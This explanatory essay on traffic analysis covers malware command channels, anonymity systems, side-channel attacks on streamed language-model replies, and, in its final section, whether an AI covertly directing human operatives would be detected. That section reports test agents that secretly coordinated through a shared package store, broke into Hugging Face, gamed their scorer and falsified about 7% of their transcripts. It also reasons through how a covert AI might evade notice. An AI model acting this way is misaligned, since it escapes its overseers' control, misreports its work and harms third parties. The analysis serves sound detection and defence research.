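The way researchers collect traffic helps explain this. In the data set described in *TrafficInstruct* (2026), the malicious connections come from malware running in a sealed test environment and the normal ones from scripts, and neither resembles real office traffic. A program could score well by learning to tell the test environment from the scripts, just as software for recognising radio transmitters may learn the echoes of a room instead of the transmitters' signals.

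A detector can encounter new malware even on a familiar network. Alageel and Maffeis's detector achieved an F1 score of 0.93 and a false-positive rate of 0.74% on espionage malware that they had kept out of its training data. They warn that looking for regular connections is not enough to find such malware, which tries to look like ordinary browsing. They measured its behaviour for only the first 15 minutes, when malware on a 300-second timer would connect three or four times. Spies may stay in a network for months, so a longer record could reveal patterns that these measurements missed.

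Good records are also of little use if the software isn't configured to report the right activity. Zeek, a widely used network monitor, logged one botnet's web connections to 4,199 destinations and its 82 spam sessions, but its default settings raised alerts for only about 2% of the malicious traffic. The figure comes from *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026), which promotes a rival tool. An experienced analyst would not rely on the default settings, but many organisations probably do.

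### Commands sent through popular services

Command traffic is harder to distinguish from ordinary traffic when it passes through a widely used service, such as a file store or a social network. The destination is no longer rare, and a group of computers contacting it may simply belong to staff who use the service. As with a messaging app, only the company that runs the service can see which account a computer used. Blocking the service would also disrupt the work of people who rely on it.

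Detection systems have often ignored traffic to popular websites. BotMiner's designers left out connections to the 100 most popular sites to save computing time, and acknowledged that a botnet could exploit this. Including those sites would close the gap but add much more innocent traffic to sort through. Even when no sites are excluded, command traffic can be hard to distinguish from innocent traffic. *Striking Back At Cobalt* (2025) examined Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool that intruders also use. It found the tool's traffic harder to detect among general traffic when it imitated encrypted web browsing than when it imitated name lookups, because more of the innocent connections resembled it.

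Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes malware that used an AI company's service in this way. The intruders left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account through the Assistants API, an interface that lets other programs use OpenAI's services. The malware collected the commands, ran them on the infected computer and left the results in the same account. It used OpenAI's servers only to pass messages, not to run an AI model.

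Microsoft's investigators found the malware in July 2025 while responding to a break-in that had gone unnoticed for several months. The intruders were running malicious code inside Microsoft's programming tools. When the investigators searched for other tools loading unusual files, they found the component that communicated with OpenAI. In its report, Microsoft attributes the discovery to this search and does not mention any suspicious pattern in the traffic. OpenAI then identified and disabled the account the malware used, which had made only a limited number of calls to OpenAI's systems.

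The investigators were already there because of the break-in, so the case cannot show how common such channels are, but it does suggest a better way to look for them. Microsoft recommends that companies list which programs on which computers connect to OpenAI's interface, and on how many days. Thousands of employees may use the service, but few will connect through a programming tool that has no reason to contact it. Flow records do not name the program that made a connection, so the search needs records from the computers themselves.

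## How much does encryption hide about who is talking and what they are doing?

Encryption hides the contents of a message but not who is communicating. The intruders who left commands in an OpenAI account encrypted them, but this did not hide which computers were collecting the commands. Hiding who is communicating takes other measures, such as relays, delays or extra traffic, and each works against only some observers.

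End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. Neither the internet provider nor the company that runs the app can read the message, but the company can normally still see which accounts are in contact. According to *On the Virtues of Information Security in the UK Climate Movement* (2025), Signal and WhatsApp encrypt one-to-one chats, group chats and calls this way, while Telegram does so only in one-to-one "secret chats" that users must choose to start.

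Relays hide the link between a user and the site or service he is using. Tor, a free anonymity network, passes each connection through three of them. The first relay has the user's address and the last has the site's, so neither has both. His internet provider sees only that he is using Tor, which may itself interest an investigator. Liu and colleagues cite a test on a campus network in which a detector identified anonymity traffic with over 93% precision, even when other traffic outnumbered it a thousand to one.

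Tor is fast enough for browsing because its relays pass data on almost at once and do little to disguise its size or timing. An observer who can watch both the user's line and the site's can match a burst of data entering Tor with a similar burst leaving it a moment later. Watching the user's line alone may be enough to recognise the site. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment with 100 websites in which the traffic carried about 6.6 bits of information about which site a user had visited. Telling 100 equally likely sites apart takes log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, so the traffic carried nearly enough information to identify the site. The task is harder on the real web, which has far more than 100 sites.

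A mix, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in 1981, holds messages until it has collected, say, 100 of equal length. It then removes a layer of encryption from each, so that they look different from when they arrived, and sends them on in random order. Someone who sees every message going in and out has a 1% chance of guessing which outgoing message corresponds to a particular incoming one. Because of the delay, mixes suit email better than phone calls.

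Padding adds meaningless data to messages, so a 20-byte message and a 900-byte message might both be sent as 1,000 bytes. Dummy messages disguise when the real ones were sent.

| Protection | Hides | From | Leaves visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption | Words, pictures and sound | The network and the app company | Accounts, times and sizes |
| Relays such as Tor | Which user is visiting which site | The user's provider, the site and any single relay | Size and timing at each end |
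| Mixing with delay | Which incoming message became which outgoing one | Even someone watching the whole network | Who uses the mix, and when |
| Padding and dummy messages | True length and timing | Anyone measuring the traffic | Addresses |

### Three matches in a million

All these protections weaken over time. Suppose an observer knows when an agent sends messages through an anonymity service and wants to find the recipient. The service has a million users, and 1% of them receive something in any one-minute window. After the agent's first message, the observer can rule out everyone who received nothing in the next minute, which leaves 10,000 innocent candidates. A second message leaves 100, and a third leaves one, alongside the real correspondent. A fourth would leave a 1% chance that any innocent person was still on the list. In general, if a share p of N users is active in each window,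 Npᵏ innocent candidates remain after k independent matches.

Habits weaken this result. If the agent always writes at nine in the evening, the people who were online at nine yesterday will often be online at nine today. If half of those active in one window are active again in the next, each further match halves the 10,000 candidates, and it takes about 13 to get down to one. Someone whose phone receives data every minute of the day will match every time, so the observer can never rule him out this way. An agent who writes at irregular hours may therefore be easier to trace by this method, although irregular hours protected wartime radio operators.

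Strict elimination also risks losing the correspondent, who would drop off the list if his phone was off just once. The statistical disclosure attack, which George Danezis proposed in 2003, avoids this by looking for people who are active unusually often after the agent sends a message. Suppose the agent sends 200 messages and the correspondent receives only a tenth of them within the minute. He will be active in about 22 of the 200 windows, while an unconnected user will be active in about two. Even among a million users, nobody is likely to reach 22 by chance.

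This reasoning also applies to Signal, because its servers have to know where to deliver each message even with the "sealed sender" feature. *No safety in numbers* (Brigham and Hopper, 2023) cites earlier work by Martiny and others showing that a record of who receives messages can be enough to work out who is talking to whom, and extends the attack from pairs to whole groups.

### The price of anonymity

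In 2018 Das and others proved a limit on anonymous messaging that they called the anonymity trilemma. Against someone who watches the entire network, a system can have at most two of strong anonymity, short delays and little extra traffic.

A service can obscure who sent a message by delaying messages or by having users send dummy ones. Suppose a million people use a service and together send one genuine message a second. If each message must arrive within ten seconds, it is mixed with only about ten others. To make every user a plausible sender, the service could hold messages for a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. It could instead keep the ten-second limit and have every user send a dummy message every ten seconds. If an hour's delay is acceptable, one dummy an hour from each user is enough. The delay multiplied by each user's rate of dummy messages must be roughly one,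 so a shorter delay requires more frequent dummy messages.

Partial protection adds less traffic and delay than full protection. Liu and colleagues describe Walkie-Talkie, a defence against website recognition that added about 31% to the traffic and 34% to the delay. A more recent defence cut an attacker's accuracy to 48% while adding 18% to the traffic. Whether this is good enough depends on how often the user gives the attacker another chance to recognise the site.

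### Recognising members of a messaging channel

Popular messaging apps are designed for speed and convenience, so they do little to disguise their traffic. *Practical Traffic Analysis Attacks on Secure Messaging Applications* (2020), by Bahramali, Houmansadr and colleagues, showed how an eavesdropper can exploit this. Suppose a government wants to know who runs a Telegram channel. If the channel is public, an official can join it and record the time and size of every post. The government then taps internet users' lines and looks for bursts of traffic that match those times and sizes. It does not need to break the encryption or get help from Telegram.

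The researchers joined more than 1,000 public Telegram channels to learn what their traffic looks like and also tested their methods on WhatsApp and Signal. With 15 minutes of Telegram traffic, their better method identified a channel's administrator with 94% accuracy and wrongly matched one user in 1,000. With an hour of traffic, it wrongly matched one in 20,000.

If a government monitored a million users, 15 minutes of monitoring would produce about 1,000 false matches and an hour about 50. That is too many people to arrest but few enough to watch for another day. The government also has to know which channel to target and be able to see its posts, so the method is much less useful for discovering a private conversation that nobody has infiltrated.

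Users can make the attack harder by sending their traffic through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel to another company's server, while browsing the web. This cut the attack's accuracy from 93% to 70%. Adding 17% dummy traffic cut it to 62%. Bahramali and colleagues argue that the apps should build in these defences, because most users will not set them up themselves.

### Conversations with language models

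A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most services send each token as it appears, so that the user does not have to wait for the whole reply. The usual encryption adds a constant number of bytes to each piece of data, so a longer piece still produces a longer packet. The gaps between packets also show how quickly the model was producing text.

In an example from *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a packet from the AI company DeepSeek was 804 bytes long. Each token came with 264 bytes of fixed data, so the packet held three tokens totalling 12 characters (804 − 3 × 264 = 12). Many phrases have that length, but a reply of several hundred tokens produces a long series of such clues, and replies on the same subject tend to produce similar series.

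McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise a topic this way. They prepared 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained software on the traffic from 80 of the versions and tested it on the other 20.

The researchers scored the software by its average precision, which is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. The paper reports that the score exceeded 98% for 17 of the 28 models, but its table shows only about a dozen above 98% and 17 above 97%. The software was worse at detecting the topic in conversations with Google's and Amazon's models, where it scored between 71% and 84%.

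Nearly half of the conversations collected were about money laundering, which makes high precision much easier to achieve than it would be in real traffic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated how well the software would perform if only one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic. For 17 models, they projected that it could find 5 to 20% of these conversations with no false alarms.

This projection depends on a small test. For several models, the paper gives a precision of 10.5% when the software finds half the target conversations. One false alarm among about 2,340 harmless conversations would produce that figure, and 2,340 is a fifth of the unrelated questions, so the test probably used about that many. Even with no false alarms in 2,340 conversations, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in 780. At that rate, an eavesdropper who found 20% of the target conversations would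 have a precision of about 1.5%, not the projected 100%. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they are extrapolating and advise caution. They also note that a real eavesdropper could collect more training data and watch the same person repeatedly.

McDonald and Bar Or warned the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to do so, and several never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of a streamed reply. When McDonald and Bar Or tested this on a model hosted by Microsoft, the score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%, probably because the timing and total length still revealed some information. They still think the attack is no longer a practical risk where this padding is used. The scores for the 28 models date from before the fixes.

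### Reconstructing the text

Zhang and colleagues tried to recover whole conversations. Their attacker first sends thousands of questions to the service the victim uses and stores each conversation with its traffic. After recording the victim's traffic, he searches the stored conversations for similar traffic patterns. A language model on his own computer then writes a likely reply using tokens whose lengths fit the victim's packets, and another model guesses the question. He sends the guesses to the service, keeps those whose traffic better matches the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times.

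The paper reports an average success rate of 95% for medical and legal conversations, but it counts an attempt as a success if the recovered text is at least 50% similar to the original. Before the attack reconstructed anything, the stored conversations already scored about 69% on the medical set and 52% on the legal one, averaged over the paper's measures of similarity. The improvement over these starting points is more informative. For legal conversations, the character-by-character similarity of the replies rose from 42% to between 49% and 94%, depending on the service. The questions were harder to recover, and their similarity in meaning rose from 47% to 58% at best.

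The same researchers surveyed the defences in use. They found that the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites grouped tokens together and padded the packets, and left them out of the attack. DeepSeek's website did neither. As far as the researchers know, only the network company Cloudflare claims to pad replies sent to other companies' programs. This conflicts with McDonald and Bar Or's account of OpenAI's fix, perhaps because the researchers surveyed OpenAI before August.

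A provider that pads its traffic still cannot protect everyone who uses its models. For example, a firm that builds a legal chatbot on the service may send tokens to its own customers one by one, which exposes the token lengths again.

### What is the agent doing?

An LLM agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks with tools such as web searches. Its traffic can be more distinctive than a chatbot's. The traffic of an agent making a picture, for example, may consist of a short description, a pause while the agent works, and then a large burst of data. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, trained software to recognise 50 agents from such patterns. The software reached an F1 score of 0.87 when the test was limited to those agents, and a median F1 score above 0.80 when the test included agents absent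 from its training data.

The researchers then tested whether the agents a person uses reveal their occupation. They divided occupations into 12 groups and counted a prediction as correct if the right group was among the software's top three guesses, which would happen a quarter of the time by chance. The predictions were correct for 74% of simulated users in jobs where language models are most useful, but for only 59% across all jobs. For 49 real people, predictions based on their stated preferences among agents were correct 69% of the time. With so few people, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

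*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) has far more data. It covers 60,000 interactions, from putting 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times. It also includes recordings of teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing software or analysing contracts. The number of team runs is 2,838 in the paper's summary, but 3,970 runs have usable recordings according to the main text.

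The software identified which model was answering with 97.7% accuracy, according to the summary. It was less accurate at identifying which of six kinds of request the user had made. The summary gives 76.7%, but the detailed results show about 67% from the replies alone, compared with 17% for guessing. For teams of agents, the detailed results show 85 to 86% accuracy in identifying the task, and 66.5 to 78% when the observer could see only one agent's traffic. Accuracy fell to 52% when the researchers trained the software on teams that worked through a central planner and tested it on teams whose members talked directly to one another, or vice versa.

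These were small, freely available models running on the researchers' own server, so the results do not show how well commercial services protect their users. The software also had the list of possible answers and the start and end points of each interaction. It would have had to give an eleventh kind of task one of its ten labels. Someone looking for one rare kind of task in a large company's traffic would need to know how often ordinary work sets off a false alarm, which the benchmark does not measure.

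### Are investigators "going dark"?

In October 2014 the FBI's director, James Comey, warned that his agency was "going dark". He argued that a court could still authorise agents to read a suspect's messages, but encryption increasingly made this impossible. A group of academics and former officials convened by Harvard's Berkman Center replied in the 2016 report *Don't Panic* that most metadata would stay unencrypted because networks need it to work. They added that new devices with cameras, microphones and other sensors would give investigators more to examine.

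The best evidence for the second view comes from cases that investigators built on metadata, such as those in Beirut and Milan. Neither Signal nor WhatsApp would have hidden the suspects' phones from the cell network.

However, metadata often cannot show what someone knew or intended, as the trial judges found with two of the accused in the Hariri case. For some crimes the content is the main evidence. Sending a photograph of child abuse produces much the same traffic as sending a holiday photograph, so only someone who can see the picture can tell which it is.

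Some services also keep very little metadata. When an American grand jury demanded a user's records from Signal in 2016, the organisation said it could supply only the date the account was created and the date it last connected. To learn the user's contacts, an investigator would have had to monitor the network while the user was communicating.

EncroChat, a company that sold encrypted phones popular with drug traffickers, is probably the best evidence of how much encryption can hide. In 2020 French and Dutch police got into the system and read users' messages, and by June 2023 Europol counted more than 6,500 arrests as a result. Police would have caught some of these people anyway, but it seems very unlikely that phone records alone would have led to so many arrests. The case also weakens the claim that encryption leaves investigators helpless, since police got the messages by attacking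 the phones instead of the encryption. Such attacks are expensive, though, and they expose innocent users too.

Nobody has good figures for how often encryption stops an investigation. The FBI used to say it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in one year, but admitted in May 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Those figures also covered locked phones, not encrypted messages.

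Metadata seems to compensate best for encrypted content when investigators already have a suspect or a crime scene and want to find the people connected to either. It helps much less when they need to know what those people are planning. Comey was right that investigators have lost something, though they can often still find out who is involved, as his critics argued.

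## Would an AI system's contact with human operatives stand out?

Suppose an AI system recruits people online, sends them tasks over encrypted channels and pays them when they prove they have done the work. It may be working for a government or a criminal, or pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. These operatives may not know that a machine is directing them. How easily could an outsider who can't read the messages notice this?

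The available evidence covers only parts of this problem. Courts in Britain and Ukraine have convicted saboteurs who took orders from anonymous accounts, apparently run by people. AI agents at OpenAI organised themselves in secret in July 2026, but they were directing one another rather than people. Software also hires people, but openly, through a website built for this. None of these cases shows an AI system recruiting people for a covert purpose of its own, so any conclusion about such a system is an inference or a guess.

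### Software that hires people

The website RentAHuman opened on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. People list their skills and hourly rates, and AI agents can search the profiles, assign tasks and pay in cryptocurrency. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described the site as probably a joke. One AI offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid them to hold it.

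For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. The site gives each poster an identifier that shows how the task arrived. People, or programs driving a browser, posted 204 tasks through the website. The other 99 came through channels meant for software.

Timing also suggested automation. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds between them. It used three display names, "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor", but kept the same identifier, as a phone keeps its IMEI when the owner changes the SIM card.

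A 28-second gap suggests that a program probably uploaded the tasks, but a person could write twenty tasks and have a script post them. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that they cannot rule out a human behind any of the accounts. Their most suggestive example is a task from an agent called "Clawdia" to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. It is an observed fact that software posts tasks for people, and a reasonable inference that an AI thought of some of them itself.

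Posting a task also does not guarantee that someone will do it. The tasks offered 12,049 places for workers, and by either of the paper's two counts, fewer than 3% were filled.

The site had a record of which tasks had come through software channels, but the workers did not know which ones they were. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including all 99 that had used those channels.

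Mehta and Deshkumar also tested seven simple rules for spotting abuse, such as flagging tasks that move the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 tasks, only one of which was harmless. This result probably overstates the rules' accuracy, because the researchers wrote the rules after deciding which tasks were abusive and tested them on the same tasks. The paper also counts 51 of the flagged tasks as abusive, but its six categories of abuse contain only 35.

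A covert recruiter could avoid such rules by making each task look innocent. One agent offered $10 for GPS-tagged photographs of a glacier, and a request for photographs of a warehouse could use almost the same words.

### What each observer could see

How much an outsider could learn depends on where the AI runs and how it reaches its operatives. The operatives might log in to a commercial chatbot and take their instructions there. An AI agent that uses a company's model might contact them from ordinary accounts on a messaging app. Or the model might run on rented or stolen computers, with no AI company involved. The table is inferred from how these services work, not from a known case.

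| Observer | Commercial chatbot | AI agent with messaging accounts | Model on hired or stolen computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operative's network | Connections to the chatbot, with times and sizes | Connections to the messaging app, with times and sizes | Connections to the messaging app, with times and sizes |
| Messaging platform | Not involved | Accounts, IP addresses and times, plus the text unless it is end-to-end encrypted | Accounts, IP addresses and times, plus the text unless it is end-to-end encrypted |
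| AI provider | Accounts, times and the full text | Everything the model reads and writes, but perhaps not who the operative is | Not involved |
| Computer host | The provider, or a cloud company it uses | The agent's connections, and its files if the host inspects the machine | Heavy computing and connections, and the files if the host inspects the machine |

Whoever monitors the operative's network learns the least. In closed tests like those of Pouryousef and colleagues, software could recognise the kind of task from encrypted traffic, but Zhang and colleagues say that an ordinary text chat reveals little beyond its length and frequency.

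Encryption in transit protects a message between the user's device and the AI provider's servers, but the provider has to decrypt it so that the model can process it. If the agent and its operatives use an end-to-end encrypted app, the agent's device still decrypts each message and passes the text to the model, so the AI provider can read a conversation that the messaging company cannot. How long the provider keeps the text depends on its policies and the law.

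Locating the machine may reveal only a data centre that serves thousands of customers. The host can look up who rented the machine, but the name and payment card may be false or stolen. If the machine was hijacked, its address leads to another victim. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and ran part of their attack from it. An investigator who traced the attack there would have found an innocent customer, much as the bearings on Long Island led to the FBI.

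Even a correct trace may not show who is responsible. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no legal identity, so a person it hires might be contracting with its developer, the account owner or the platform.

A host that does look inside its machines can learn a great deal. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack. The company, which hosts AI models and data, recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions by matching its own records with logs from a machine the agents had used. The agents had encrypted many of the instructions and files they sent, but Hugging Face deciphered most of them using an AI model.

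### How police caught remotely directed saboteurs

On the night of 20 March 2024, fire damaged two warehouses in Leyton, east London, that held supplies for Ukraine. According to the judge's sentencing remarks (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Rex v Dylan Earl and others*, 2025), the attack was ordered by the Wagner Group, a Russian military contractor by then under state control. Its recruiter used the Telegram name "Privet Bot", but nothing in the judge's account of the facts suggests that the recruiter was a program.

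In 2023 and 2024, a Telegram channel with more than 500,000 subscribers openly advertised an account called Privet Bot, publishing at least eight invitations for people in Europe to write to it about attacking Ukraine's supporters. Anyone could see the account, but not who replied to it. Dylan Earl, a young drug dealer from the Leicester area, was one of the people who replied.

Earl passed the job to Jake Reeves, who recruited his friend Nii Mensah. Mensah brought in two more men. None of the four knew the purpose of the attack at the time.

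Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed* says local police investigated the fire at first. Counter-terrorism detectives took over after a fire at another of the Ukrainian company's warehouses, in Madrid. They arrested Earl three weeks after the London fire and found his messages with Privet Bot on his phone. The police account doesn't explain how they came to suspect him, so phone records may have mattered more than it suggests.

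The evidence against the others was mostly physical. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS used new National Security Act legislation*, cameras filmed two of the men at the warehouse, and traffic cameras and phone analysis traced their journey in a car registered to its driver. One of them dropped a knife with his DNA on it. Police arrested him and the third man in August, more than four months after the fire.

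In May 2025 a young Ukrainian, Roman Lavrynovych, set fire to two London houses and a car linked to the prime minister, Keir Starmer. He took orders on Telegram from a Russian speaker called "El Money". The court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026) say he left home by bus in the early hours of 8 May. The Metropolitan Police's *Two men convicted of conspiracy to commit arson* lists white spirit on his trainers, his DNA on a petrol can and shop camera footage of him buying white spirit. Police also recovered Telegram messages between El Money and Lavrynovych's accomplice, Stanislav Carpiuc.

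A court jailed the two men in June 2026, but El Money's identity never emerged, according to Global News' *2 men sentenced to prison for arson*. The former head of the investigation thought El Money was probably in Russia and used methods much like those of Russian intelligence. His successor said there was no evidence that El Money was a "state threat", Kyiv Post reports. Russia's role is therefore much less certain here than in the Leyton case. The recruiter escaped in that case too, and the judge wrote that "no Russian national was exposed to discovery or capture".

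Deleting messages helped the plotters only a little. Earl told a contact to delete their messages, and police could not recover much of the exchange, but they recovered enough to convict both. In Odesa, handlers told a recruit to erase his correspondence, but investigators still found evidence on his phone, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian agent behind arson attacks in Odesa region*. That account comes from Ukraine's security service, which is not a neutral source.

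A handler who cannot visit the scene needs proof that the work was done. Mensah livestreamed the Leyton fire to Earl, and Lavrynovych and the Odesa recruit filmed their own fires. UA.News' *Russian agent sentenced to 15 years for setting fire to Ukrzaliznytsia equipment* (2026) and Censor.NET's *Arson attacks ordered by Russia* describe two other Ukrainian cases in which arsonists filmed their fires. The films could also incriminate the arsonists if police seized their phones.

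In the two London cases, investigations began with fires, and the messages identified accounts but not the people behind them. An AI's operatives would probably be exposed in the same ways, because they would still need to buy petrol, travel and send back proof.

Police solved these cases, however, so the operatives were probably less careful than average. Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Associated Press has counted at least 192 attacks across Europe that Western officials link to Russia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A man who set fire to homes linked to Starmer* (2026). That number does not show how many of the attackers were caught.

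### The agents' message board

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they could all fetch software packages from a shared store called Artifactory. On 8 July one agent began leaving messages there for others to find. The agents wrote these messages as directory names.

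METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had joined the board by 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of about nine a minute. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

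OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice that its agents were communicating. According to its technical report, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board around 26 May. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents probing the internal network. Staff traced this to a test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call responders advised no need to stop it.

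The agents then used Artifactory so heavily that it broke down on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, removed the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the new board appeared a day later.

Unusual requests connected with access rights triggered the next alert on 19 July, eleven days after the first message on the new board and six days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own investigation. The two companies made the connection by comparing their records. The public first learned of the message board on 5 August,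 according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI owned the machines and could have read every message, since the board was not encrypted. It reported that by early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood that the board existed or why it mattered. The alerts came from network probing, a breakdown and odd requests, not from the messages. Microsoft similarly found the SesameOp malware by investigating a break-in rather than by noticing the malware's traffic. The OpenAI case shows that a provider can have complete records of secret coordination and fail to act on them.

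Reading the records afterwards was also slow. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They had to leave much of the reading to AI models, which they call "often-unreliable", and they estimate that this used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services.

The transcripts were also partly inaccurate. In about 7% of them, the agents ran one command while making the transcript show another. Most of these substitutions seem to have been small tests, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, not people. An AI trying to deceive human investigators might falsify its records more thoroughly. This is speculative, but it is a reason for a provider to keep logs where an agent cannot change them.

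The board also had no single control station. Its best-known coordinator sent only about 10% of the assignments while it was active, and the agents it instructed often gave instructions to others. An analyst who expected one central account surrounded by many followers would have missed most of the organisation.

The agents' contact with the computers they had taken over at Hugging Face was more regular. A script on these machines fetched new commands every five seconds from a public data set on Hugging Face's own site and returned the results there. The steady timing resembled an ordinary botnet's, but Hugging Face's machines could be expected to contact that site.

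None of this shows how AI agents would behave with human operatives, who need persuading and take hours to answer. OpenAI had also switched off many of its usual safeguards for the tests. It says the safeguards in its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe, but that is the company's own judgement after the event.

### Would the pattern stand out?

An AI system could direct many more people than a human handler could, and at any hour. If one messaging account wrote to 200 operatives who never wrote to each other, the platform's metadata would show a hub with 200 spokes. A separate account for each operative would hide the hub, unless all the accounts connected from the same machine.

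Fast replies would be another clue. Suppose a human handler answers 20% of messages within a minute, including those that arrive at night. The chance that he answers ten unrelated messages in a row that quickly is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. An AI could answer every message within a minute, so a platform would soon have good evidence that software was running the account.

But this would only show that the account is automated. Shops, banks and news services also run accounts that answer at all hours and write to thousands of people who don't know one another. If a platform had 500,000 automated accounts and five of them directed saboteurs, searchers who identified every automated account would find one guilty account in 100,000. We can safely infer that an AI handler would look different from a human one, but we can only speculate about whether it would look different from a customer-service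 program.

An operative who takes instructions from a commercial chatbot has even better cover. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A test that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of them would flag 12,000 innocent people. If 100 users were operatives and the test found 80 of them, fewer than 1% of the people flagged would be operatives, which is the same problem that made SKYNET's scores so hard to use.

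The remedy is again a second check on independent evidence, such as the text of the flagged conversations if the provider has kept it. If that check cleared 99% of the innocent users and still flagged 90% of the operatives, 120 innocent people and 72 operatives would remain.

The second check would be much weaker if the instructions looked harmless. The men who burned the Leyton warehouse did not know why they were doing it, and an operative who only photographs the building needs to know even less. A provider might have to connect several innocent-looking conversations to see the plan. If the AI divided its work among several providers, each might see too little to make that connection.

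An AI could also avoid much of the pattern by working through intermediaries. According to the judge, Privet Bot needed to instruct only Earl, and friends or acquaintances recruited the other men. An observer of the recruiter's messages to the Leyton group would have seen a single contact rather than a hub. Replying more slowly and sending fewer messages would also make an AI less conspicuous. But with these precautions, an AI would lose the speed and scale that would make it more useful than a human handler, and the police can arrest anyone in the chain. They got evidence against several others from Earl's phone.

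With no AI provider involved, the searchers would depend on the messaging platform and the host. Many customers rent powerful computers to run language models, so a covert AI's rented computer would look much like theirs. The owner of a hijacked computer may notice that it is slow or that the bill has risen. How often either sign would lead to a covert AI is speculative, and the Hugging Face case offers little guidance because those agents were breaking into systems and leaving thousands of traces.

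For an AI that does use a commercial provider, the first arrest might be much more dangerous than it was for El Money. The police would have the exact wording of the AI's messages from the operative's phone. The provider might not know the operative's name or messaging account, but it could search its stored text for the same sentences. If the provider still had them, the search could lead to the account running the agent and to its conversations with every other operative. This is an inference from how such services work.
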